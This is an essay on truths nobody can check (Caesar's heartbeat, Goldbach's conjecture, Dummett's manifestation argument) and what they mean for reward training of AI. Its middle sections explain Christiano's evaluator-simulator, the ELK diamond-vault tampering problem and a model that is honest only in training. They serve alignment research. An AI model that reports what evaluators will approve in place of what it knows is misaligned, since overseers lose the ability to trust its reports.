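# Truths nobody can check, and whether AI training can aim at them

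## Questions that nobody can check

For some questions, no available test can tell a correct answer from an incorrect one. Did Julius Caesar's heart skip a beat as he crossed the Rubicon in 49 BC? Was the number of dinosaurs that ever lived odd? What is Alice thinking now, as she sits across the room with her eyes shut? Most people would say that Caesar's heart either skipped a beat or did not, and that nobody will ever find out which. Philosophers have argued for decades over whether that opinion makes sense. The argument now matters in practice because developers train AI systems by rewarding answers that an evaluator approves, and an evaluator who cannot check an answer has to judge it on some other basis.

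### Five ways for a check to fail

In the simplest case, nobody has checked yet. The Riemann hypothesis, Bernhard Riemann's 1859 statement about the distribution of prime numbers, was such a case until November 2026. That month Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with Claude, the company's language model. The International Business Times, in *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), reported that the proof was certified a day later by two organisations behind Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof step by step.

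Other checks are possible but take too long. Alpöge's proof runs to about 17 million lines. A person who read one line a second, without sleep, would need about 197 days to read it, and understanding it would take much longer. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, expected that mathematicians would need some time to digest it. A computer checked it in less than a day, so whether a check takes too long depends on who or what does it.

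The evidence about Caesar's heartbeat is lost. A doctor taking his pulse could have settled the question, but no record or physical trace survives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* (2001) uses the example of whether Socrates sneezed in his sleep the night before he drank the hemlock. The dinosaur question is of the same kind, once someone defines what counts as a dinosaur, including whether to count birds and unhatched embryos. Even an estimate within a millionth of the true total would leave odd and even about equally likely. On a mailing list for logicians, Alan Weir raised a similar question, whether an even number of elephants died on that day a thousand years earlier. He suggested that most mathematicians would not care, but might well still believe that the statement is true or false. Hamilton (2020), in *Tim Chow on Bivalence and Unknowability*,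 replied that the question was empirical, not mathematical, and that nobody in our world has any means of verifying the answer, which is compatible with Weir's remark.

Sometimes the evidence never existed. The British philosopher Michael Dummett imagined a man, Jones, who dies without ever having faced danger. Was he brave? Caesar's case involves an event whose traces vanished, but the event that would have produced evidence about Jones never took place. Wright, in *Dummett and Revisionism* (1981), remarks that the example leaves no room for evidence on either side, let alone proof.

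Finally, a question may have no answer. Suppose a novelist writes that her heroine has either a brother or a sister, and never settles which. If fictional characters have exactly the properties that their authors give them, "Does she have a brother?" has no correct answer. Philosophers say that there is no fact of the matter. Vague words can have the same effect, as when someone asks whether a shade midway between red and orange is red. More evidence would not help, because these questions have no answer to find.

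Questions about Alice's thoughts are harder to classify. We can check a program's prediction of her next remark by waiting to hear what she says, but her remarks are only a sign of what she is thinking, and she may be lying or mistaken. Brain scans may one day make claims about her thoughts routine to check, or a thought may leave no trace after a few seconds. It is also possible that nothing in her head is definite enough to make one description of it right and a slightly different one wrong. Someone who doesn't know what she is thinking may also not know which of these is the case, and the right reply depends on which it is. A sensible speaker gives a degree of belief if the evidence is lost, but if there is no fact of the matter, "probably yes" is as much a mistake as "yes".

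### Truth and bivalence

The word "truth" needs little explanation in easy cases. "The moon is spherical" is true if and only if the moon is spherical, and philosophers called deflationists hold that there is little more to truth than this pattern. The dispute about truth begins with statements that nobody knows how to settle. The standard example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism* also uses, is Christian Goldbach's 1742 conjecture that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. The number 28, for instance, is 5 + 23.

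No known method is sure to produce either a proof of Goldbach's conjecture or a counterexample. If the conjecture is false, some even number breaks it, and a finite search would find that number and confirm the failure. If it is true, checking cases one by one would never end, and only a general proof could settle the matter. Such a proof may not exist. The conjecture might therefore be merely unchecked, like the Riemann hypothesis, or it might be true and unprovable.

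AI systems have begun to work on statements related to Goldbach's conjecture. 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a proof by OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra that every even number greater than two is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. This is weaker than Goldbach's conjecture, which would imply it because a prime has exactly one prime factor. The proof left the conjecture open, because a number with an odd number of prime factors need not be prime (8 = 2 × 2 × 2 has three).

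Truth is verification-transcendent if a statement may be true even though nobody could recognise, even in principle, that it is. The encyclopedia's term is "recognition-transcendent". Bivalence is the principle that every meaningful, non-vague statement is either true or false. Semantic realism is the view that we understand some statements by grasping truth conditions that may be verification-transcendent. For a semantic realist, understanding Goldbach's conjecture means knowing how the even numbers would have to be for it to be true, whether or not anyone could find out. Semantic anti-realism ties truth to what someone could recognise or justify. For an anti-realist about arithmetic, understanding the conjecture means knowing what would count as a proof of it.

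Whether a truth can be checked "in principle" depends on who counts as a possible checker. If only people alive now count, then a skipped beat of Caesar's heart in 49 BC is a verification-transcendent truth. If a doctor who might have been standing beside him also counts, it is not, and the anti-realist has less to explain away.

Anti-realists do not usually claim that Goldbach's conjecture is neither true nor false. Their model is intuitionism, a school of mathematics that accepts a statement only when someone can prove it. For an intuitionist, proving a statement false means showing that no proof of it is possible. If somebody showed that Goldbach's conjecture can have no proof, they would have proved it false, so nobody could ever show that it has neither a proof nor a disproof. The intuitionist therefore asserts neither that bivalence holds for such statements nor that it fails.

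### Bivalence without undetectable truth, and the reverse

Dummett often wrote as though realism were just the acceptance of bivalence. Wright found at least four separate commitments under that name: bivalence for statements that no procedure is sure to decide, the possibility of verification-transcendent truth, the view that understanding any statement means knowing its truth condition, and the principle that whenever a statement is true, something makes it true. He argued that a person can hold either of the first two without the other.

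Someone who accepts bivalence for Goldbach's conjecture thinks that it is true or false, and admits that nobody can guarantee finding out which. To arrive at verification-transcendent truth, she must also move from "nobody can guarantee that there is a way to find out" to "there may really be no way to find out". The intuitionist rejects that step for the reason just given, and it isn't automatic in any case. Someone who has not done the division cannot guarantee that 8,051, which is 83 times 97, has factors other than 1 and itself, but it does not follow that 8,051 could have lacked them.

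Conversely, Wright took from the philosopher John McDowell the point that truths may escape detection even if not every statement is true or false. He illustrated this with the vague word "bald", since he applied bivalence to vague statements too. The point also holds for the narrower principle defined above. For example, somebody may think that Caesar's heart did skip a beat and that nobody can now recognise that it did, but also that "the novelist's heroine has a brother" is neither true nor false. That statement is not vague, but the novelist never settled whether she has a brother.

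A short argument seems to reconnect the two commitments. Either Jones was brave or he was not, so one of those statements is true. There is no evidence for either, so there is a truth that nobody can detect. Wright replied that the argument wrongly assumes that an either-or statement is always true only if one of its halves is. For example, it can be true in a novel that the heroine has a brother or a sister, while neither "she has a brother" nor "she has a sister" is true. This reply exposes a gap in the argument, but it does not show that Jones's courage is like a detail that a novelist left blank. Jones is a real person within the example, so many readers will want a reason to accept the comparison. Much then depends on whether something must make each truth true, and whether any fact about a man who never met danger could make it true that he was brave or that he was not.

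Bivalence and verification-transcendent truth raise separate problems for anyone marking answers. If Goldbach's conjecture is either true or false, exactly one of the answers "true" and "false" should be marked correct. Verification-transcendence concerns whether the marker could ever learn which.

### Realism about the world

Semantic realism is a thesis about truth and understanding. Realism in the more familiar sense is the thesis that things like rocks, moons and hearts exist, and are as they are whatever anyone thinks or says about them. Dummett held that this thesis about the world has no literal content beyond the thesis about truth, because the older dispute over realism relied on metaphors. One side compared the mathematician to an astronomer, who discovers things, and the other to a sculptor, who makes them, but neither comparison fits well. He proposed that philosophers should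 ask what notion of truth applies to the statements in question, which would give them a definite disagreement.

Michael Devitt objected that someone can hold one thesis without the other. He asked "What has truth to do with Realism?" and answered that on the face of it there was no connection. His counterexample is an idealist who believes that only sense-data (items of experience such as patches of colour) exist. This idealist could hold that the arrangement of sense-data makes every statement about physical things true or false, whatever anyone thinks and however hard the arrangement is to discover. He would then be a semantic realist who denies that there are any mind-independent rocks. Few philosophers have accepted Dummett's identification of the two theses, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Alexander Miller has argued, however, that Dummett's arguments can still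 bear on the dispute about the world even if the identification fails.

Devitt's point guards against the common mistake of treating an argument that nobody can grasp a verification-transcendent truth condition as an argument that what Caesar's heart did depended on our opinion. Someone can accept that the facts about his heart don't depend on our opinion and still doubt that our sentences can describe facts nobody could detect. A similar doubt can arise about the sentences a machine produces.

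### Training on reward

A language model is a program that, given some text, assigns a probability to each possible continuation. Developers first fit it to a very large body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts that writing well. In reward training, which comes afterwards, the model produces several answers to a question and an evaluator scores each one. The evaluator may be a person, a second model that imitates people's judgements, or a program such as Lean. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable, and the cycle repeats over a great many questions. If r(q, a) is the score of answer a to question q, the procedure pushes up the average of r(q, a) over the answers that the model gives. The properties of an answer affect this calculation only through its score.

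Truth therefore influences the training only as far as the evaluator can detect it. When Lean does the scoring, a faulty proof scores zero, even if no human could have found the fault. When the question is about Caesar's heart, the answers "yes", "no" and "nobody can know" get whatever score the evaluator happens to give them, perhaps for a confident tone or for agreement with its own guess. The designers may want true answers, but the algorithm works from the score, and a false answer can score well. One model might learn to state what is true as far as it can tell, and another to state what the evaluator will accept. On questions where the evaluator judges correctly and both models know the answer, they score the same, so those scores cannot show which model the training has produced. The two may answer differently about Caesar, but nobody can check those answers.

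Can developers train an AI to report truths that its evaluators cannot check, or only to say what those evaluators would accept? The answer depends partly on what truth is. If anti-realists are right, "true" may just mean that no possible evaluator could fault the answer, though actual evaluators miss many faults that a possible one could find. If semantic realists are right, an answer could satisfy every possible evaluator and still be false.

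## The target of training and the reward that stands in for it

Developers who train a model by reward have to choose a target, which is whatever makes an answer correct by their standard, and a signal, which is the measurement they use to compute the reward. For questions about Caesar's heart, the target might be the truth, but the signal has to be something the developers can obtain, such as a historian's approval. Approval is a poor guide to truth when the model has worked out something the evaluator cannot check.

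### Accessible and inaccessible information

In June 2020 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), proposed an informal definition of the information that training can draw out of a model. Information becomes accessible through direct checking or through transfer. In direct checking, a person tests a claim against information that is already accessible. Being able to do this once during training is enough. In transfer, the simplest model that supplies some accessible information may also supply further information, which then counts as accessible too. For example, if the simplest way to predict tomorrow is an accurate simulation of physics, the same simulation may also predict next year, although nobody waited a year to check its predictions. Accessible information is everything that these two mechanisms reach when people apply them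 repeatedly, and the rest is inaccessible.

Christiano explained the idea mostly through pairs in which one thing is easier to check than the other. We can check Alice's next remark more easily than her thoughts, what a bank statement shows more easily than how much money its owner has, and whether a machine breaks tomorrow more easily than whether one of its components is damaged. He was unsure about some cases, including predictions a year ahead, because he did not trust transfer to work reliably. He thought it was especially unlikely to work for Alice's thoughts. A model that predicts her remarks well probably contains something like a representation of her thoughts, but turning that representation into a description takes extra machinery that predicting her remarks does not require.

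Inaccessible information differs from verification-transcendent truth. Hidden damage may be inaccessible to the people who train a model, yet an engineer could check for it by cutting the component open. The definition also depends on what people can check at the time, so information can become accessible as instruments improve. Caesar's heartbeat is inaccessible too, but a model is unlikely to know more about it than we do.

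Flint (2020), in *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*, imagined people who have machine learning but no Newtonian mechanics. They train a model on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it accurately predicts later positions. Flint presumed that such a model has in some sense discovered Newton's laws. To get it to state them, the people reward it for accurate predictions and for short, plausible descriptions of what is going on. Since they don't know the laws, they cannot check the descriptions against them, and they end up rewarding plausibility. A commenter doubted that the model would have discovered Newton's laws, because ancient astronomers predicted the positions of the stars without them. If the model had learned something like the ancient methods, an honest report would be false, since honesty only requires a model to state its own best estimate.

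### Why the score cannot favour the honest reporter

Christiano's argument compares three models. M answers only accessible questions, such as what Alice will say next. M* is an honest reporter, which uses all of M's machinery, and some more, to describe what she is actually thinking. Developers can favour M* over M by rewarding plausible and consistent statements about her thoughts, because M produces none. But a third model, which Christiano called BAD, can also earn this reward. BAD is an evaluator-simulator, which answers each question by working out which answer would most please the person training it.

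L(x, y) is the loss, a penalty that the developers compute for answer y to question x. A low loss is equivalent to a high reward.

1. The developers compute L(x, y) during training, so they can check its value. The value is therefore accessible.
2. M's machinery predicts accessible facts well, so it can predict the loss of each possible answer.
3. BAD gives the answer with the lowest predicted loss. If the predictions are right, L(x, BAD(x)) ≤ L(x, M*(x)) for every question x, because M*'s answer is among those that BAD could have chosen.
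4. BAD's average loss is therefore no higher than M*'s, whichever loss the developers chose.

Extra checks do not change this. Developers who also test answers for consistency, or who hire a stricter evaluator, have only defined a new L, and the same steps apply to it. This is one reason Christiano doubted that schemes to assist the evaluator, such as debate between models, would be enough on their own.

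M*, the honest reporter, can at best tie with BAD, and it ties only if its answers always receive the lowest possible loss. But true answers sometimes look wrong. *Introduction to inaccessible information* (2021) gives an example in which a model predicts that Bob will refuse ice cream, and somebody asks why. The true explanation is that Bob refuses ice cream every third day and today is one of those days. "He refuses it on cold days, and today is cold" is false but more convincing, and an evaluator who prefers it gives M* a higher loss than BAD.

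The argument assumes that BAD can predict the loss accurately and that the loss depends only on the answers. A model that has learned little about its training may do better by reporting honestly. If developers could penalise how a model arrives at an answer, M* and BAD might give the same answer and receive different losses. BAD takes more computation than honest reporting, because it has to find out what is true and then decide what to say. But BAD may have the shorter description, because it needs only to substitute one question for another, while M* needs machinery for putting M's representations into words. Christiano did not see how to exploit the difference in computation without giving up the preference for simple models, which he thought important for good performance.

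Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a related result in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their formal model, some facts are hidden from the people asking the questions, and no training strategy that gives feedback only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback is perfect throughout training. Perfect feedback removes the penalty for truths that look wrong, but an agent that says what people would judge true can still get full reward. The theorem does not rule out a strategy that usually produces honest agents.

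### An example with a thousand questions

Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gives it one point whenever its answer matches the one the evaluator favours. The evaluator can check 800 of the questions, and both an honest reporter and an evaluator-simulator get all of those right. On the other 200 she relies on her impressions, and the answer she favours is true 85% of the time. The honest reporter is right on 95% of those 200, and its errors are independent of hers. The simulator always gives the answer she favours.

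The simulator earns 1,000 points and gives 800 + 170 = 970 true answers. The honest reporter gives 800 + 190 = 990 true answers, but its score depends on how often it agrees with the evaluator. With only two possible answers, they agree when both are right (0.95 × 0.85 = 0.8075) and when both are wrong (0.05 × 0.15 = 0.0075), which is 81.5% of the 200 questions, or 163. The honest reporter therefore earns 800 + 163 = 963 points, and training pushes the model towards the simulator, which gives 20 fewer true answers. Of the 37 points the honest reporter loses, on average 28.5 are on questions where its answer is true and the evaluator's is false, and only 8.5 are on questions where its answer is false and the evaluator's is true.

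The result depends on the numbers chosen. If the simulator predicted the evaluator's verdict on only 80% of the 200 questions, it would earn 960 points and fall behind the honest reporter. If the evaluator favoured the true answer on 97% of them, a perfect simulator would give 994 true answers to the honest reporter's 990. Honest reporting yields more true answers only where the model is right more often than its evaluator. The example also assumes that each of the 200 questions has a correct answer and that somebody could count the true answers, which the developer cannot do.

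### The diamond in the vault

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, made this problem the centre of its work. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system's predictor takes camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted footage, and the system carries out actions whose footage they like. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or put a picture in front of the lens, and the footage would still look fine. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor's calculations must somehow reflect the tampering. The paper calls this latent knowledge, and the problem of getting the system to report it became known as ELK.

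They considered adding a second output, the reporter, which answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" from the predictor's internal state. People would train the reporter on simple scenes where they are sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do well on those scenes. The direct translator converts the predictor's own picture of the room into human terms. The human simulator gives the answer that a person watching the footage would give. If people label the training scenes without mistakes, the two reporters give identical answers on them and receive identical losses. They disagree only when the vault's actions produce tampering that no person could spot, and the human simulator then reports that the diamond is safe.

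Christiano and colleagues used the Game of Life, John Conway's grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules, to show why training might find the human simulator. Suppose the predictor tracks every cell, while people see only the total number of live cells in large blocks of the grid. People explain these totals in terms of objects, such as a group of five live cells that drifts diagonally. The human simulator has to contain the rules people expect these objects to follow, while the direct translator has to contain the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object. As the objects get larger, the patterns grow faster than the rules, so the direct translator becomes the longer program. A training process biased towards short programs would then favour the human simulator.

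The researchers limited ELK to questions with unambiguous answers. They counted a case as a failure only if the model understood the question, gave a plainly wrong answer and evidently had the knowledge to give a better one. They had no formal definition of that knowledge. They excluded questions such as whether an object assembled atom by atom "is really a strawberry", because it is unclear what would count as one. A solution to ELK would therefore not show how to handle questions that have no answer.

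Christiano put the chance that the problem is solvable in the worst case at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for solutions, received 197 proposals, and paid out $274,000 in 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions. One group of proposals, described in ARC's *ELK prize results*, would reward a reporter for being sensitive to what happens behind the footage. For example, two worlds might have identical footage, with the diamond safe in one and stolen in the other by a thief who hacked the camera. The human simulator gives the same answers in both worlds, so this reward would penalize it. But the reward would not defeat BAD in Christiano's general form, which could vary its answers between the two worlds however the reward required.

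### Looking inside the model

Flint drew a more radical conclusion from Christiano's argument. Machine learning searches a large space of possible models for one that scores well. Flint thought this an odd way to make anything, like running a chopstick factory where one department makes chopsticks of all shapes and another returns only a score for each. The method has worked because recognising a good solution is often easier than designing one. Flint argued that where the evaluator cannot recognise an honest model from its answers, developers need to look inside the model and understand how it works. He also wanted more systems to be designed deliberately, as engineers design aeroplanes and microwave ovens.

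Christiano replied that the success of design in other fields was a reason for hope, but that in AI, search was far outperforming design. He thought AI designers might one day narrow the gap. Another commenter, who worked on hand-written learning algorithms, said that inaccessible information was still a very hard problem even for those algorithms. Even if the algorithm is easy to read, what it has learned from a book may not be. Christiano's reply weakens Flint's case for design more than his case for looking inside, which doesn't require anyone to give up search.

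ARC has since moved in that direction. *A Bird's Eye View of ARC's Research* (2024) set out a plan to find explanations of a model's behaviour that are less strict than proofs, and ARC expected an explanation of a particular behaviour to help with ELK. By 2026 most of its published work concerned the step before that, estimating a model's behaviour from its weights. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an ARC researcher explained the approach by asking whether whole numbers up to 2³⁰ more often have an even or an odd number of prime factors. Each even case scores +1 and each odd case −1, and the aim is to estimate the average. Someone who samples would score m numbers and divide the total by m, assuming that the rest are similar. The alternative is to start from an estimate of zero, because there is reason to expect even and odd cases to balance, and to let each number examined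 change only its own share of the average, which means dividing the total by 2³⁰.

This second estimate makes its own assumptions, which are that even and odd cases balance and that the result for one number is no guide to the result for another. But it does not assume that unexamined numbers are like examined ones. The same caution applies to the 200 uncheckable questions in the example above. True answers to the other 800 would be good evidence about them only if the model produced all its answers in the same way, and a simulator's answers would mislead anyone who assumed they were all honest. ARC hopes to estimate how often a model would fail on cases that never came up in testing, and then train the model to lower that estimate. It also hoped to detect answers that look good for the wrong reasons, which would apply directly to the simulator. But the researcher wrote that he could not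 begin to say how such detection would work, and ARC had largely set it aside.

Christiano has taken charge of this work again. *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) describes a plan to explain why a network behaves as it does in training, use the explanation to predict how it will behave elsewhere, and define a better loss from the prediction. One possible finding is that a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. The plan will work only if such explanations exist, which he thinks very likely, and if finding them is not much harder than training the network, which he gives less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. Nobody yet has a working method for making a model report what it knows in the cases that ELK describes.

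### Truth as a target

Even if no score can favour the honest reporter, the evaluator's own practice gives developers a reason to keep aiming at truth rather than at approval, which they can measure. Suppose that she approves the answer "The diamond is in the room", and later opens the vault and finds a piece of glass. She will say that she made a mistake, not that the answer was correct until she opened the door, because she was judging it by where the diamond was.

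On this view, a target fixes what counts as an error, and a signal is evidence, possibly misleading, about whether an error has occurred. A doctor reading a thermometer is trying to find out the patient's temperature, even if the thermometer is faulty. If approval were the target, the evaluator could never approve a wrong answer, and nobody could call the human simulator's report about the stolen diamond a failure. Christiano illustrates the harm this would do with a company run entirely on easily checked measurements, which would use up everything it did not measure, including its customers' goodwill and the quality of its code, while its figures still looked good.

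The vault example shows that truth can differ from the verdicts evaluators actually give. It does not show that truth can go beyond every verdict a possible evaluator could reach, which a semantic realist might want it to show. An anti-realist can agree that the evaluator made a mistake, because she could have recognised the truth all along and did discover it by opening the vault. Nobody can check Caesar's heart in this way. A realist will say that the standard is the same one a cardiologist applies to a living patient, and that only the evidence is missing. An anti-realist will ask what makes it the same standard when nothing could ever count as meeting it.

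### Whether the target does any work

A critic can accept that truth differs from approval and still object that aiming at truth makes no difference to the trained model. The training algorithm responds only to scores, so if two developers use the same signal, they will train the same model, even if one says she is aiming at truth and the other says he is aiming at approval.

The objection is right about the algorithm, but developers also choose the training signal, and their aim affects that choice. Christiano and colleagues considered asking a trusted person to operate the vault and try to fool other people who watch the footage. She knows whether she tampered with the camera, so her answers are better training data than the observers'. A developer who cared only about the observers' approval would have no reason to use her answers instead. Even with her answers, the reporter could learn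 to imitate a very thorough human investigator and still miss an attack that no human could understand. The method in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model under oversight of varying quality, so that in use it can draw on the model's knowledge of what an ideal evaluator would accept. Developers would have reason to use this method only if they thought actual evaluators fell short of some standard.

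The target also determines how developers treat disagreements between the model and the evaluator. In the example with 1,000 questions, a developer who aims at approval will count 37 of the honest reporter's answers as errors. One who aims at truth will expect many of the 37 to be the evaluator's errors, and will want to change the scoring. Christiano and colleagues suggested penalising an answer only when the evaluator is confident that another answer is clearly better, and training a second model to point out how she might be wrong. Suppose she marks only the 100 uncheckable questions she feels sure about, out of 200, and favours the truth on 99% of them. The honest reporter is still right 95% of the time, so its answers match hers on about 94. Its score is now about 6 points below the simulator's, down from 37, and about 5 of those 6 points come from its own mistakes. If she marked none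 of the 200, both would score 800.

When two models tie, developers have to judge how each will behave on questions outside training. If the target is approval, both models have fully met it. A developer who aims at truth has a reason to look for further evidence, for instance by testing the models on questions whose answers she knows but has withheld from training, or by examining how they produce their answers. ARC's plan also depends on aiming at truth, since a loss based on explanations would be pointless if developers wanted only approval.

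The critic can reply that all these uses depend on other evidence about the truth, such as the operator's memory or a withheld answer. No such evidence exists for Caesar's heartbeat, so the target can guide developers there only indirectly, by leading them to prefer a model that has reported honestly on questions they could check and to rely on it for the rest. This answers the charge that the target is idle, because it affects which model they choose. But they still can't tell whether the model's answer about Caesar is true, and they have to assume that "true" means the same thing there as for questions somebody can check.

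## Dummett's manifestation argument

A developer who relies on an honest model for the truth about Caesar's heart assumes that "true" means the same thing there as it does for a living patient. Dummett argued against that assumption in what philosophers call the manifestation argument. He held that understanding a sentence could not consist in grasping a truth condition that might hold without anyone being able to detect it, because such a grasp would never show in anything a person did. One example philosophers use is the sentence "Socrates sneezed in his sleep the night before he took the hemlock". A realist thinks this sentence is true if Socrates sneezed and false if he did not, even though nobody will ever find out.

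### Meaning and use

Dummett took the idea that a word's meaning is its use from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. He wrote that the meaning of a mathematical statement "determines and is exhaustively determined by its use", and he argued that the same holds for all statements. He compared a statement to a chess piece, whose powers consist only in what the rules let it do, so a player can't make his bishop stronger by privately thinking of it as stronger than other bishops.

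His reason was that people use statements to communicate. If a speaker attached something to a sentence that made no difference to how she used it, no hearer could become aware of it, so it could not be part of what the sentence conveys. (A companion argument, the acquisition argument, concerns how anyone could have learned such a meaning.) Dummett therefore disliked the original case for intuitionism, though he valued its logic. L. E. J. Brouwer, who founded the school, held that each mathematician constructs numbers and proofs in his own mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Dummett (1925—2011)* explains that this seems to make the meaning of a mathematical term a private object that only one person can reach.

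A speaker can often show that she understands a sentence by stating what it means, but Dummett thought that not all understanding could be shown this way. His reasoning, as Raatikainen (2010) sets it out in *The Semantic Realism/Anti-Realism Dispute and Knowledge of Meanings*, was that if understanding always consisted in being able to state a meaning in other words, nobody could learn a language without already having one. He concluded that some of our knowledge of meaning must be implicit. Dummett thought we can credit a person with implicit knowledge only if we can say how someone who has it would behave differently from someone who lacks it.

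### The argument step by step

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on realism, Alexander Miller lays the argument out as a reductio, which assumes the realist's view and derives a contradiction from it. It concerns any class of sentences, D, for some of which we have no method that is sure to settle them. Slightly shortened, and with this report's term for undetectable truth, the steps are:

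1. We understand the sentences of D.
2. If we understand them, we know their truth conditions.
3. If we know their truth conditions, what we know are potentially verification-transcendent truth conditions. (This is the realist's assumption.)
4. So we know potentially verification-transcendent truth conditions. (From 1, 2 and 3.)
5. Understanding a sentence consists in having a practical ability.
6. If 2 and 5 are right, then any knowledge we have of such truth conditions shows when we exercise the abilities that make up our understanding.
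7. So if we know such truth conditions, our knowledge shows in those abilities. (From 2, 5 and 6.)
8. So our knowledge of them does show in those abilities. (From 4 and 7.)
9. Our knowledge of them does not show in those abilities.
10. Steps 8 and 9 contradict each other.
11. So step 3 is false.

The contradiction shows only that at least one of steps 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9 is false. Dummett and Wright reject the realist's assumption in step 3, although Dummett at one point rejected step 2 instead, explaining understanding without truth conditions. Raatikainen denies that speakers must know truth conditions (step 2). Philosophers who regard understanding as a state of mind deny that it consists in a practical ability (step 5), and Miller has questioned the link between knowing a truth condition and displaying that knowledge (step 6). John McDowell and philosophers who appeal to the way sentences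 are built from words reply that speakers do display this knowledge, which contradicts step 9.

### What a competent speaker can do

Speakers can sometimes plainly show that they know a sentence's truth condition. A person who understands "this is bitter" can taste the food to find out whether the sentence is true. Wright treats this as a core ability and distinguishes it from the neighbourhood abilities that accompany it. Someone who understands "it's raining", for example, can also collect evidence of rain, infer that the street is wet, and say of another person that he believes it is raining.

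Wright grants that someone who understands a statement can weigh evidence for or against it, or recognise that nothing she knows bears on it. She can draw some of its consequences and pick out beliefs that would commit a person to it. She also knows when it is appropriate to say that somebody believes or doubts it, and what his believing it would explain. Take the sentence about Socrates. If an old letter turned up in which a prison guard mentioned the sneeze, she would count it as evidence. She can infer from the sentence that Socrates slept that night, and she can see why someone who believed it might suspect that Socrates had a cold.

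All of these are neighbourhood abilities. The speaker lacks the core ability, which is recognising whether the sentence is true. Wright argues that we can describe all the neighbourhood abilities without mentioning a truth condition that might hold undetectably. He concludes that there is no good reason to credit the speaker with knowledge of such a condition, and he takes this redundancy to establish step 9.

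A realist can answer that knowledge of truth conditions explains why these abilities go together. The speaker counts the guard's letter as evidence, but not a letter about Socrates's appetite, because the speaker knows what it would be for Socrates to have sneezed. Wright himself describes the truth-conditional view as postulating a thread that binds all the abilities together. An anti-realist will reply that the thread could instead be knowledge of what would warrant asserting the sentence. (Warrant is not the same as whatever an evaluator happens to accept.) The list of abilities does not settle which explanation is better, and step 9 depends on the anti-realist's.

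### Understanding a sentence through its words

Most people who read the sentence about Socrates have never seen it before, yet they understand it at once. According to the compositionality reply, they can do this because they know what the words mean and how the sentence combines them, so they need no access to that night in 399 BC. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on challenges to metaphysical realism considers this perhaps the realist's most persuasive reply. On this reply, speakers show that they understand the sentence in the realist's way when they agree that Socrates either sneezed or did not, whatever anyone believes about it.

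Anti-realists such as Neil Tennant and Wright answer that this agreement only reflects a common mistake about truth. People learn to apply "true" where they can tell whether something is so, then overgeneralise it to cases where they cannot. A realist can respond that the extension is the simplest one available. A speaker knows from her own case that either she is sneezing now or she is not, and she applies the same pattern to Socrates. People constantly use words beyond the cases from which they learned them, usually without error, so the anti-realist needs a reason to think that this extension goes wrong. She cannot just say that it goes beyond what anyone could recognise, because the manifestation argument was supposed to show that this is a fault.

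Alvarado (2006), in *Manifestation and Compositionality*, gives a further reason for looking at words. A language contains infinitely many possible sentences, and each speaker has used only a few of them. If speakers had to demonstrate their understanding of every sentence separately, nobody could count as knowing a language. The relevant abilities must therefore concern words and the ways of combining them. Alvarado imagines that the Huns had ruled the West for a thousand years and destroyed every record of Rome. People could still understand the statement that Brutus stabbed Caesar, because they could use the names, the verb and the past tense correctly in other sentences. Similarly, someone can understand "Oedipus is in severe pain" when Oedipus gives no sign of it, if she uses "severe pain" correctly of herself and of people who do show it.

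Tennant had anticipated this reply. He argued that in any undecidable sentence we can identify at least one part responsible for its undecidability, such as the phrase "every even number" in Goldbach's conjecture. We show our grasp of such phrases in arithmetic by recognising proofs, and that ability does not guarantee that every statement containing them is true or false. Alvarado objected that this misses the point, because the realist says that the words give the sentence its meaning and never claimed that they also supply a way to decide it.

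An anti-realist may still say that being able to use the past tense for events we can check does not amount to understanding it for events we cannot. Alvarado asks where our understanding would then stop, and gives the example "every atom has a nucleus". Nobody has examined every atom, so if unexamined cases put a sentence beyond our understanding, most scientists do not understand their own theories. If partial evidence is enough for us to understand claims about atoms, it is hard to see why it is not enough for claims about numbers.

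This dilemma is weaker than it looks. Anti-realists can accept that physicists understand the sentence, since step 1 of their own argument is that we understand such sentences. They can say that the physicists' understanding consists in knowing what would justify the sentence. They can treat the past tense the same way, giving it a single meaning for events we can check and events we cannot. Compositionality explains how a person could come to understand the Socrates sentence from ordinary skills with words, but it does not show whether those skills amount to a realist's understanding or an anti-realist's. Alvarado also admits that his solution fails if context contributes to a sentence's meaning in ways that no general rule captures.

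### McDowell's reply and the weaker challenge

McDowell thought that the ability Wright was asking for is an everyday one. Someone who can use a sentence to make an assertion knows what she would be asserting, and McDowell regarded it as a platitude that the content of her assertion is the condition under which the sentence would be true. So anyone who sincerely says that Socrates sneezed that night displays her knowledge of the sentence's truth condition by saying it, even though she may be unable to recognise whether that condition held.

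*The Manifestation Challenge* (Shahmir and HosseinKhani, 2018) follows the dispute from there. Wright accepted the platitude that the speaker knows the sentence is true if and only if Socrates sneezed, but he asked what gives her a conception of how Socrates could have sneezed undetectably. He accused McDowell of conflating a sentence that we have no sure method of deciding with one that can be true without anyone being able to tell. The accusation relies on the distinction Wright used to separate bivalence from verification-transcendent truth.

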